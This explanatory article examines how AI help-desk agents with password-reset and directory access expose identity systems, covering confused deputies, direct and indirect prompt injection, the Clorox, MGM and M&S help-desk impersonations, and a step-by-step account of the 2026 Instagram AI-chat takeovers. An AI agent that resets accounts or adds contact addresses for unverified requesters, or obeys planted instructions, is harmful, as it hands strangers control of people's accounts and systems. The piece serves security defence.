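# AI agents with access to password resets and company directories: how they expose internal systems and how access control prevents it

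## How an AI agent reaches an identity system

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can trigger actions in other software. Companies now give these agents work that the help desk used to do. When an employee or a customer reports that a password no longer works, the agent sends a reset link, unlocks the account or looks up who manages the application. To do this, it needs access to the organisation's identity system, the software that records who the users are, checks their logins and controls what they can access. Anyone who can put text in front of the model therefore has a route to the identity system through the agent, which is safe only if the identity system still takes account of who that person is.

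Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, divide an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. A help-desk agent may have both, using retrieval to look up a colleague and execution to reset a password. A reset can give the wrong person access to an account, and a lookup can also do harm by revealing how the organisation is structured.

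### The vocabulary of access control

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that person or program may carry it out. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. The airline might well withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Both employees have proved who they are, and only their authorization differs. The same difference between looking up one named person and printing the full list arises whenever a company connects an AI agent to its staff records.

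Those records sit in a directory, the identity system's database of people, groups, roles, devices and applications. Many organisations add single sign-on, which lets one login open many applications. After the login, the identity system issues an access token, a digital credential that lets a program call a service within stated limits called scopes. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the standards involved. OAuth governs how systems issue and deliver tokens, and OpenID Connect builds on it to establish who the user is. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, relies on both.

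Scopes are coarse permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope that lets a program send email does not specify the recipient, the task or the person who wanted the message sent. By the same reasoning, a permission to reset passwords does not specify whose password the program may reset on a given occasion, or at whose request.

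A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Programs need such accounts to run unattended, and administrators often give them wide permissions because a program stops working when it lacks one it needs. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, however, every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Someone can list those permissions in advance for a payroll program, but an agent picks its actions as it goes. Booth and colleagues asked industry how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the agent will need to do. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the replies and, on its project page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), still invites comments.

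### From "I am locked out" to a reset link

Suppose someone contacts a company's support line and says "I am locked out". The software that runs the agent puts those words in a prompt with the company's instructions and a description of each available tool. The model then produces text, which can include a reply to the caller, such as a question about which application has the problem, and a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. For example, a tool call might name "send a reset link" and supply an application and an address.

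The model acts only through ordinary software, which reads its tool call, attaches a credential and passes the request to the identity system or to a service in front of it. That service checks the credential, creates the reset link and sends it. The software then adds the result to the prompt, and the model produces the next reply. The service receives only a credential and some values, and has no direct contact with the caller.

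*Password reset AI voice agent*, an August 2026 documentation page from ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments, describes an agent that helps callers reset passwords by telephone. The agent establishes which application the caller means, searches for it, asks further questions if several match, and confirms the choice. It then asks whether the caller wants the reset link by email, by text message or read aloud as a web address, and delivers it that way. None of these steps establishes who is calling. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a link that can be read aloud probably leads to a general reset page, which can require proof of identity from whoever opens it. But someone then has to make sure that the page does require it.

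### Where the requester's identity gets lost

The caller's identity can be lost at three points on this path, and the first is the chat itself. A recovery service has to talk to people it hasn't identified, because they can't log in. ServiceNow's *Password Reset for Virtual Agent* documents a text-chat product that lets people reset passwords and unlock accounts without logging in, but requires a login to change a password. At this point the agent has only what the visitor typed, which becomes a problem if a later step treats a typed name or email address as proof of identity. The product also blocks another reset for 24 hours, which slows repeated attempts but does nothing about a successful one. As written, the rule would also stop the rightful owner from using the same chat to recover the account during that time.

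The requester's identity can also be lost when the tool runs, because the credential attached to the tool call may belong to someone else. It may be a service account or the personal login of the employee who built the agent. Microsoft documents the second case for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. An employee who makes an agent can connect a tool with their own credentials, and everyone who later uses the agent then acts through the maker's account. A user might retrieve information or carry out actions that only the maker has permission for. Copilot Studio allows both maker and user credentials unless an administrator changes the setting. In a post on agent identity, NIST repeats the old advice against sharing credentials, arguing that sharing defeats accountability. If a log shows only the shared account, an investigator cannot tell from it who was in the chat.

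An administrator can require an agent to use each user's own credentials. The user then signs in, and the agent can do only what that user could have done directly. Microsoft warns that scheduled and background agents fail under this setting, since nobody is there to sign in. The problem is harder for password recovery, because the person who needs the reset cannot sign in. A recovery tool therefore has to use authority that the requester does not have, and its safety depends on the checks made before the reset.

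The last place where a check on the requester can be missed is the receiving service. It carries out a well-formed request from a program it recognises because its developers assumed the program had already checked the requester. The program's developers may have assumed the service would do it. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the AI tool involved in the Instagram takeovers of 2026 "functioned as intended", but a separate code path failed to check the requester's email address against the account.

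Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, a system must check every access to every object for authority, and designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier answer. This principle is harder to follow in long chains of software. Surapani and colleagues observe that when one agent hands part of a task to another, the description of the task shrinks or changes, and the last program may present a valid credential for an action that no longer has any clear connection to what the person authorised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that withdrawing a permission in the middle of a long task has to interrupt the agents working on it, which a single check at the start cannot do.

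### Account recovery as a second way to log in

Account recovery lets someone back into an account after they lose a password or another means of login. Saxe (2021), in *Account Recovery (v3)*, an article for identity professionals, describes it as an alternative authentication mechanism and concludes that it must be at least as secure as the login it replaces. Otherwise both users and thieves will use recovery instead of the login.

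Saxe gives an example from his own family, which held shares through an online portal. Every year he needed the tax forms and had forgotten the password, so he recovered access by entering his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth. He then collected the documents and logged out. The portal never required a new password or notified the account holder. The strength of the password was irrelevant because an attacker could choose whichever was easier, getting past the password or answering the recovery questions.

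An account is only as secure as the easiest way into it. Requiring two checks together, such as a badge and a code, makes one way in harder, but an attacker can still use any other. A company can require a password and a hardware key at login and lose the benefit of both if a support chat will reset them for anyone who knows an employee number.

Saxe compares password reset links to concert tickets, which admit whoever holds them. A link is therefore no safer than the mailbox or telephone that receives it, and choosing where to send it effectively decides who gets the account. In the telephone agent's procedure, this choice arises in the harmless-sounding question of whether to send the link by email or text message. The caller's answer can be enough to take over the account if the service accepts a new address, but it matters little if the service sends links only to an address already on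 file.

NIST's digital identity guidelines allow account recovery to be less convenient than ordinary login and to involve long waits, because people should rarely need it. They also require notifying the account holder of every recovery. Companies install support agents largely to make recovery quick, which conflicts with the guidelines' approach.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

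Tymshare offered its customers a compiler that could write debugging output to a file the customer named. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, so the company gave it permission to write in the folder that held the statistics file. The same folder held the company's billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

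Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each inadequate. Programmers could stop the compiler from writing outside the customer's own folder, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. They could block writes to the company's folder, but its name did not exist when they wrote the code, and some people had a right to put files there. They could block writes to the billing file, but then somebody would have to amend the compiler each time another sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct when they wrote it and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. The same can happen with agents. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a company approves for reading a calendar and that later gains access to email or payments, with no change to its code and perhaps no new review.

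Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". Tymshare gave it permission to write statistics, the customer gave it permission to write debugging output, and it could not specify which permission it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and permit its use. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and no one could pass a capability for the billing file without already holding one.

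A company gives its help-desk agent permission to reset passwords, and a caller tells the agent which account to reset. If the permission covers every account and nothing limits callers to their own, a caller can name a colleague's account and have the agent reset that password. This is the confused deputy problem, first described with a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and overwrote it when a user gave the file's name as the destination for output. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the condition formally, using the example of an employee who may not read the salary database and an agent that may.

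None of that requires a language model, but a model can also be confused about whose instructions it has received. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack completely with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's words to the database separately, as data that it never reads as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the company's rules, the caller's message and the text of any document the agent opens as a single sequence of tokens, the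 fragments of text that a model processes, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some passages as data, or train a model to give their own instructions priority, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely, because they do not create a boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

The outlook is better for the systems around models than for the models themselves, because Hardy's remedy still works in the software that carries out tool calls. That software can check each call against the permissions of the person being served, whatever text led the model to produce it. Surapani and colleagues' working rule is to treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself. Without such a check, David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could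 do with direct access to the tools.

### Three ways to steer an agent

Some attackers use the agent as its makers intended and request something that no check forbids, such as a list of the people who hold a certain role or a password reset link sent to a new address. The request contains no hidden instruction, and a model that follows its instructions perfectly may still grant it. The system lacks authorization checks, and better training of the model can at most partly replace them.

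Some attackers impersonate a user by supplying the name, email address or personal details that the service accepts as proof of identity. Authentication has then failed, and every later permission check can work correctly but still give the attacker that user's access. Limiting each user to their own permissions does not help much in this case, though it does confine the loss to what one account can reach.

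An attacker can also plant instructions in a support ticket, email or shared document that the agent will read later. This is indirect prompt injection, which Kim and colleagues distinguish from the direct form by what the attacker can reach at the time of the attack. In the direct form, the attacker controls part of the agent's input, for example by typing a message into its chat to override the operator's rules, whereas an indirect attacker has no access to the agent and relies on it to find the planted text. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores job applications, where a candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text and an unsuspecting recruiter then runs the model on it.

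Planted text is hard for access control to stop because the login can be genuine, as the recruiter's is, and the permissions correct. In a help desk, the person who opens the ticket may be an administrator, and the agent then follows a stranger's instructions with an administrator's permissions. Attackers can also combine methods, for example by impersonating an employee to get into a chat and then attempting direct prompt injection there.

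### What one account leads to

The internal infrastructure at risk consists of login services, servers, administrator roles and business records such as contracts, customer files and support tickets. Outsiders seldom reach these in one step. They commonly start with a single employee account, because single sign-on gives whoever controls it access to every application the employee uses. The mailbox is often the most useful of these applications, since other services send password reset links there. In many organisations, an ordinary account can also search the company directory.

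Administrator roles differ in kind from other permissions because they include the power to change who has access. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with an imaginary user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can read a file, one must check not only the file's access list but also whether O'Hara can change the list, or change the rule about who may change it, and so on. Anyone who can reset an administrator's password and receive the new one indirectly holds the administrator's powers. A support agent that can reset every password is therefore one of the most powerful accounts in the company, even if its only assigned job is to help with forgotten passwords.

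An attacker can use a list of administrators to pick out the few accounts worth targeting among several thousand, although the list alone doesn't give access to them. A directory often also includes each person's job title, department and manager, which are the details an impersonator needs to make a convincing call to the help desk.

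## Password resets by human help desks: Clorox, MGM Resorts and Marks and Spencer

An AI agent that resets passwords usually takes over work that people did by telephone, and attackers fooled those people too. The most detailed account of such an attack comes from Clorox, the American bleach maker. On 22 July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT contractor that had run its help desk for a decade, over a cyberattack in August 2023. The call details below are Clorox's allegations, but recordings support them and the complaint includes three partial transcripts, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

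### The calls to Clorox's help desk

Clorox had told Cognizant never to reset credentials without first verifying who was asking, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*. From January 2023, help-desk workers were supposed to send callers to MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the worker had to ask for the caller's username and their manager's name. After a reset, the worker had to email the employee and the manager. Managers from the two companies met weekly, and Clorox says Cognizant's own notes marked the staff as "educated" on the new procedure in February 2023, as CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures* reports.

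The fallback questions were weak, since an impersonator with access to the company directory could probably have answered both. According to Clorox, the caller did not have to answer either one.

On 11 August 2023 someone posing as an employee called the help desk and asked for a new password for that employee's account with Okta, a single sign-on provider. The worker asked the caller to connect first to Clorox's virtual private network, an encrypted link into the internal network. The caller had no password for that either, and the worker reset both. The caller then said that the Microsoft multi-factor authentication wasn't working, and the worker reset that too. In further calls that day the caller had the help desk reset the Microsoft second factor and the Okta credentials again, and change the phone number that received the employee's login codes. Clorox alleges that nobody ever verified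 the caller's identity and that the worker never sent the notification emails.

The new password alone would have been of little use while the login still required a second factor from the real employee's device. Resetting the second factor removed that obstacle, and changing the phone number sent later codes to the attacker. The missing emails could have warned the real employee that someone else had requested a reset. An attacker who already controls the employee's mailbox can delete such a warning, which is a good reason to send one to the manager too.

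Once inside, the attacker gathered information about Clorox and picked out a second employee, who worked in IT security. By Clorox's account, the attacker called the help desk twice more and got it to reset that person's Okta and Microsoft second factors, moving from an ordinary account to one with privileged access to the network. The repeat calls worked even when different Cognizant employees answered, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Freezenet's *Clorox Hacked Using Sophisticated Technique of Asking for Passwords*.

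Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours, but to contain it the company had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Shops ran short of its products, and sales volume fell by 6% over the next six months. Press accounts of the complaint differ. CPO Magazine describes calls over two days and a ransomware attack, while The Record puts the calls on one day and notes that Clorox never confirms whether ransomware was involved.

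### The dispute over who was responsible

Clorox wants $380 million plus punitive damages. Most of the $380 million is for lost business, and $49 million is for what it spent on repairing the damage. The company has also reported recovering $100 million from insurance. Clorox attributes only part of the harm to the resets. It also accuses Cognizant of delays in closing the affected accounts and of failing to restore databases that another contractor later restored. The $380 million is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of one bad reset, because the claim covers the whole episode.

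Cognizant blames what it calls Clorox's "inept internal cybersecurity system". In a statement printed in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Cognizant argues that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The statement does not address the recorded calls.

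Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case go ahead. The surviving claims include gross negligence, which the 2013 contract exempted from its cap on damages. The law firm Hunton notes in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the court treated credential resets as critical security functions, not low-level administration. The judge ruled on whether the allegations could support a claim, not on whether they are true.

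Cognizant's defence has a close parallel in software, where a program that resets passwords and the program that calls it may each rely on the other to check the requester. Clorox and Cognizant are arguing over a similar question of who should have checked the caller. Clorox has the stronger argument here if its account of the procedures is right. Even if Cognizant wasn't in charge of cybersecurity in general, only its help desk worker could have asked the caller for proof of identity before the reset.

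### MGM Resorts and Marks and Spencer

A month after the Clorox attack, intruders disrupted MGM Resorts' hotels and casinos. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, said the breach began when someone deceived MGM's IT help desk, according to The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023). Okta, whose customers included MGM, had warned customers in August about callers who impersonated employees and persuaded help desks to give them duplicate access. Bradbury counted five victims, including MGM and its rival Caesars, as Claims Journal's *Hackers who Breached Casino Giants MGM, Caesars also Hit 3 Other Firms* (2023) reported.

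The attackers are the main source for what happened after the call. The ransomware gang ALPHV claimed to have gained "super administrator" rights in MGM's Okta system and global administrator rights in its Microsoft cloud, the highest level in each. The gang also said it kept these rights after MGM's staff shut down Okta servers and locked themselves out. The gang had reason to exaggerate, but Computer Weekly points out that Okta's earlier warning had described this kind of access. BTW Media notes that MGM's public filings confirm neither the help-desk call nor the route into the network. The filings also don't support the popular story that the call took ten minutes.

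MGM expected the attack to cut profit by about $100 million, according to Palmeri (2023) in *MGM Resort's devastating computer hacking*. The Nevada Independent reported that one-time expenses such as consultants and lawyers came to less than $10 million. MGM's *Notice of Data Breach* (2023) told customers that an unauthorised party had obtained personal information about some of them on 11 September.

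Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S), told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that attackers had entered the company's systems on 17 April through impersonation and that M&S detected them two days later, according to the Irish Examiner's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by 'sophisticated impersonation' of third-party*. The Grocer reports that Norman said the point of entry partly involved a third party, and that M&S was hard to defend because an attacker could try any of 50,000 people and needed to succeed only once. "Sophisticated impersonation" would fit a call to a help desk, but it does not establish that anyone reset a password, or which permissions the attackers gained next.

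Norman confirmed that the attack involved ransomware but would not say whether M&S had paid, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S Chair Details Ransomware Attack, Declines to Confirm if Payment Was Made*. M&S estimated the loss at £300 million of operating profit. It lost about £10 million of profit each week it could not sell online and expected insurance to cover more than a third of the total, Digit reports. Norman denied that the company had left a back door open and said it had tripled its cybersecurity staff.

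### From one reset to administrator rights

Defenders worry about an attacker who impersonates an employee and persuades the help desk to reset a password or a second factor. Single sign-on then gives the attacker access to the employee's applications. There, the attacker looks for someone with more powerful access and takes over that person's account, or finds another way to gain administrator rights. Clorox alleges that all of these stages occurred in the attack on its systems. For MGM, Okta described the first stages, but the attackers themselves claimed the last. M&S has confirmed only the impersonation and the eventual damage.

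Investigators have linked many such attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose group of English-speaking criminals known for impersonating staff to help desks. British police arrested four people in July 2025 over the attacks on M&S and two other retailers. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) cites sources who also connected one of them with the MGM attack. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports that he and another member pleaded guilty in June 2026, but to an attack on Transport for London. *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (US Department of Justice, 2026) concerns text-message phishing and cryptocurrency theft. None of these outcomes establishes who called Clorox's help desk, and SecurityWeek describes the group's link to that attack as unconfirmed.

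A proper identity check on the first call would have stopped the Clorox attack. The later reset for the IT security employee gave the caller far more access than the first, and a stricter procedure for it might also have stopped the attack. Cognizant's staff seem to have handled both resets the same way.

### Whether software would do better

People don't follow security rules consistently, even when they know them. Schneier on Security's *Asking for Passwords* (2007) describes a 2007 test in which the inspector general overseeing the US tax agency had callers ask 102 agency workers to give their username and temporarily change their password to one the caller suggested. Sixty-one complied, including managers. These were ordinary staff rather than help desk workers, so the rate may not apply to help desks. But an attacker who is refused can call someone else. If each call independently had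 the same chance of success as in the test, an attacker making three calls would have a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Software can remove this variation. Programmers can write the reset function so that it runs only after another system has confirmed the requester's identity, so a persuasive caller cannot get an exception. This is the best argument for automating the help desk, and the Clorox case supports it, because the company alleges that workers did not ask two required questions despite a written procedure, weekly meetings and recorded training.

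The argument holds only if the reset function itself enforces the check. An AI agent that is instructed to verify callers but can reset passwords without doing so is in much the same position as Cognizant's staff, who had a procedure but could reset passwords without following it. Clorox could also have given its human help desk a reset tool that stayed locked until MyID confirmed the caller, and this would have protected accounts just as well as the same lock on an AI agent's tool.

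Exceptions are hard to eliminate, even with self-service password resets. Clorox already had a self-service tool, and the attacker bypassed it by calling the help desk. Darren James, a product manager at Specops Software, which sells password tools, told CPO Magazine that contractors should offer self-service resets that work on any device and at any time, so that nobody needs an exception. But some employees will lose their phone, password and laptop on the same day, and a company must either leave them locked out or keep another way in, which an attacker can try to use by claiming to be one of them.

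In principle, people are better than software at noticing a suspicious caller. The Clorox caller claimed to have lost two passwords and a second factor, called back repeatedly and wanted a new phone number on the account. An alert worker might have found this odd without any rule about it, and might also have noticed hesitation or an evasive answer. But a worker who answers the third call may not know about the first two, whereas software can count resets across all calls and hold the next one for review. For example, the 24-hour block in ServiceNow's chat product would have prevented the repeated password reset on the first Clorox account.

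Human and automated help desks can both leave good evidence. The Clorox lawsuit is so detailed because recordings preserve what the caller asked for and how the worker replied. An automated desk can store the conversation with every tool call and its result, and an investigator can search those records much faster than hours of audio, provided they include who asked for each reset. Automation has a clearer advantage in sending warnings, because a program can email the employee and the manager after every reset without anyone having to remember.

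An attacker who finds a flaw in an automated help desk can exploit it quickly and repeatedly. Deceiving a human help desk takes a persuasive speaker and several minutes per call, and a trick that works on one worker may fail on the next. An automated desk can hold many conversations at once, at any hour, and if it lacks a check, it lacks it for every caller. Instagram's account recovery had this kind of flaw in 2026, when it lacked an email check. Software can also be easier to fix, since one correction closes the gap for everybody, whereas Cognizant's staff had supposedly learned the right procedure six months before the calls.

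The number of accounts an attacker can reset matters more on a consumer service than inside a company. Each consumer account mostly exposes its own holder, so an attack that works a thousand times does roughly a thousand times the harm. Inside a company, the slowness of a human help desk offers little protection, because a few logins can be enough. Clorox says its attacker needed only two employees' logins to reach privileged access.

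## Instagram's AI-assisted account recovery, 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking a support chat to send password resets to email addresses they controlled. It is the largest documented case of an AI agent giving strangers access to accounts. Journalists first reported that the attackers had easily tricked the chatbot. Meta, which owns Instagram, later blamed a missing check in other software.

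### What Meta announced in March

Meta (2026) announced in March that it was rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram to solve account problems from start to finish. The assistant usually replied in under five seconds. It could act for the user, for example by resetting a password or updating profile settings, at first only on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, in select cases in the United States and Canada. Most of the risk comes from these locked-out users, because they have not yet proved who they are.

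Meta had good reasons to automate account recovery. The security blog Cybersecguru, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), complained that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta says its agents raised the number of users in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025 (Isaac and Tan, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, New York Times, 2026). Meta did not explain how it counted these users, and a simple count of completed recoveries would include any thief who passed for the owner.

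The March announcement also described a different AI system that had stopped an account takeover. It detected a login from a new location, followed by a password change and profile edits, each of which looks harmless alone. The Instagram attackers made sure their location would not look new before they opened the chat.

### How a takeover worked

The attackers circulated videos of their method on Telegram, a messaging service. According to Krebs on Security, an attacker first used a VPN to make the connection appear to come from the target's home town or nearby. The attacker then started a password reset for the target's account. Instagram offered several ways to continue, and the attacker, still not logged in, chose the AI support assistant, as 9to5Mac describes.

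In the chat, the attacker gave the target's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address. According to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the attacker then typed the code into the chat, a password reset button appeared, and the attacker entered a new password.

The false location reportedly kept Instagram's automatic protections from reacting. Location is weak evidence of identity, since many people live in any one area and anyone can rent a connection there. The code was a worse failure because it looked like a proper check. A code is evidence of identity only if Instagram sends it to an address already on the account, since a correct reply then shows that the person in the chat can read the owner's mail. If the code goes to an address the person has just typed, they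 only need to read their own mail, so the attacker could pass without guessing, stealing or intercepting anything.

Meta's letters to the attorneys general describe a reset link, not a code. The tool may have used both, or Meta may have simplified its description. The difference matters little to the account owner, because either one would have let the attacker set a new password, and it went to an address the attacker had chosen.

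Many of the targets had short usernames, which collectors buy on a grey market. Stealing them used to take more skill. Thieves had to trick the owner into revealing a password, break into the owner's email, or bribe a phone company employee to move the owner's number to another SIM card, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The people behind one Telegram video claimed to have taken usernames worth more than half a million dollars in total.

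Other attackers wanted an audience and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Similar posts appeared on the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017 and became the best-known example in the press. According to The Next Web, Meta confirmed that someone had hacked that account but disputed that they had used this method.

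### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story on 1 June, relying on the hackers' claims and videos. Most early coverage blamed the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that the chatbot, like human support staff, is eager to help and can be persuaded or tricked. The Next Web argued that a human agent would have routinely checked the requester's identity, though Clorox's allegations about its help desk are a reason to doubt that.

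On 5 June, Meta told the attorneys general that the support tool had worked properly, and that the bug was in a separate code path that should have compared the requester's email address with the one on the account. When the two differed, the system should have rejected the request, but it sent the link anyway. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told the New York Times that some "internal back-end checks failed" and that the AI agent was not the cause.

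The journalists' and Meta's explanations conflict less than they seem to, because the journalists had seen the chat and Meta was describing the software behind it. If a model passes along whatever address it receives, and the next program fails to compare that address with the account's records, the result will look exactly like the videos. In the published descriptions, the attacker needed only one plain request and did not tell a story of hardship or argue with a refusal.

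Meta is reorganising the whole company around AI, so it has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug. It has not published the model's instructions or any chat logs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was also supposed to refuse unfamiliar addresses and failed to. But Meta's explanation is specific, and it appears in formal notices to state officials. It also fits the scale of the attack. Models vary in how they respond to the same request, so a model that had to be persuaded to break a rule would probably have refused some of the time, whereas a missing address comparison would let every attacker through.

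The software that issues the reset should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, even if the journalists were right that the chatbot had been persuaded. This check would have stopped the attack under either explanation, because the software would have rejected a stranger's address however the attacker worded the request to the chatbot. Meta could instead train or instruct the model to turn down strangers' addresses, but attackers would then look for wording that still worked.

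Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift reached much the same diagnosis before Meta's letters. He said Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls", according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*.

In its letters, Meta doesn't say whether the assistant had permission to add an address to an account. It mentions only a link sent to an address that was not on the account. In the videos, the attacker asked the assistant to add an address, and Krebs on Security reported that the assistant did this as part of its standard reset procedure. If the assistant did have permission, comparing the new address with the old one could not be the whole check, since an owner who has lost the old mailbox would always fail. Such an owner needs another way to prove the account is theirs, which is the hard part of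 any recovery procedure.

### Whether this was prompt injection

Experts who spoke to Reuters called the attack prompt injection. Willison (2026), who coined the term, disagreed, writing on 1 June that the attack "hardly even qualifies". He was astonished that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot that could skip through the entire recovery process. He advised never letting a support bot take over an account in a single step.

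Willison has the better argument. Nobody has shown that the attackers' request overrode any instruction from Meta, as a direct prompt injection would. Calling the attack prompt injection also suggests the wrong defence, because a filter that looks for manipulative or hidden text would have found none here. A real owner who had changed email providers and forgotten the password might type exactly the same request, and only the account's records could help tell the two people apart.

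Schneier, a security technologist, thought Meta had probably blocked this tactic but that many others remained and "cannot be blocked as a class". In his view, chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. He published this on 4 June, a day before Meta's letters, so he was responding to the account in which hackers had manipulated the chatbot through conversation.

He is right about persuasion, for the reasons David C gave. But programmers can block the kind of tactic used in the Instagram case by writing a reset service that never sends a link to an address the owner has not already confirmed, whatever request the model sends. A reader made this point in a comment under Schneier's post and added that the AI should not have direct access to the reset tokens either.

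A model should not decide who owns an account, and Meta's own Rule of Two, a guideline for agents that read untrusted text, supports similar caution. It is much safer for a model only to find out what the visitor needs and start a procedure that other software controls. The Instagram case gives no strong reason to keep models out of that role.

Part of Schneier's worry still applies despite this distinction. Each action that a company connects to a chat relies on another program to check it, and one of Meta's programs failed to do so for at least six weeks. According to Meta's product page, the assistant can also change contact information and set up two-factor authentication. Either task could lead to an account takeover if the software behind it had a similar gap.

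### How many accounts

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected in total, 30 of them in Maine. Meta's letter to Nebraska gives 37 for that state and explains that the company counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised party had probably entered. Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of these people may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts.

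Isaac and Tan, who saw internal Meta documents, reported that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts and that attackers breached 20,000 of them. The smaller number agrees with the official count. The article doesn't define "affected". One guess is that the other 14,000 or so are accounts where an attacker reset the password but could not log in, perhaps because the owner had two-factor authentication. The documents also recorded more than 3,500 accounts whose usernames the attackers had taken and changed, about one in six of those breached. The damage to these owners is the easiest to establish, since Meta says it doesn't know what personal information, if any, attackers viewed in the other breached accounts.

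ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats the official figure as a US total. However, the Maine form requires the total number of persons affected, without limiting it to the United States, and the state figures suggest that the total includes users in other countries. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population and 67 of the affected users. If the rest of the country were similar, the national total would be around 6,700, a third of the official figure. Most of the victims therefore probably lived outside the United States, although two small states are a poor sample, especially if owners of valuable usernames cluster in large cities.

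The official figure averages roughly 450 accounts a day over the period in Maine's listing. Meta told the attorneys general that attackers could have reached contact details, dates of birth, private messages and connected accounts. Someone who controls an Instagram account may also be able to get into other services linked to it.

### When the attacks began

Maine's listing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, but some reports suggest an earlier start. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites Telegram messages, reviewed by 404 Media, in which people claimed that the flaw had existed for several months. According to GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, a summary of the New York Times story, hackers found the bug in March. A republished version of the same story gives May in its text and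 March in a photo caption, so the newspaper may have changed one date but not the other.

If the attacks had started by 17 April, hackers found the flaw before May. They could have found it in March, weeks before the first takeover that Meta identified, because Meta was already offering the assistant to some locked-out users by then. The April date is the best supported, but it is safer to read it as the start of the known attacks than as the day the flaw appeared.

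Sources also disagree about when Meta first responded. Ars Technica's *Hackers duped Meta AI support chatbot to steal celebrity Instagram accounts* (2026) dates an emergency patch to 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. Krebs on Security, citing Cybersecguru, reports a patch sometime that weekend and says word of the method was spreading on Telegram on 31 May. Meta may have made an early repair that did not work, or Ars Technica may have the wrong date. Meta has not publicly explained the difference.

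### Whether two-factor authentication stopped it

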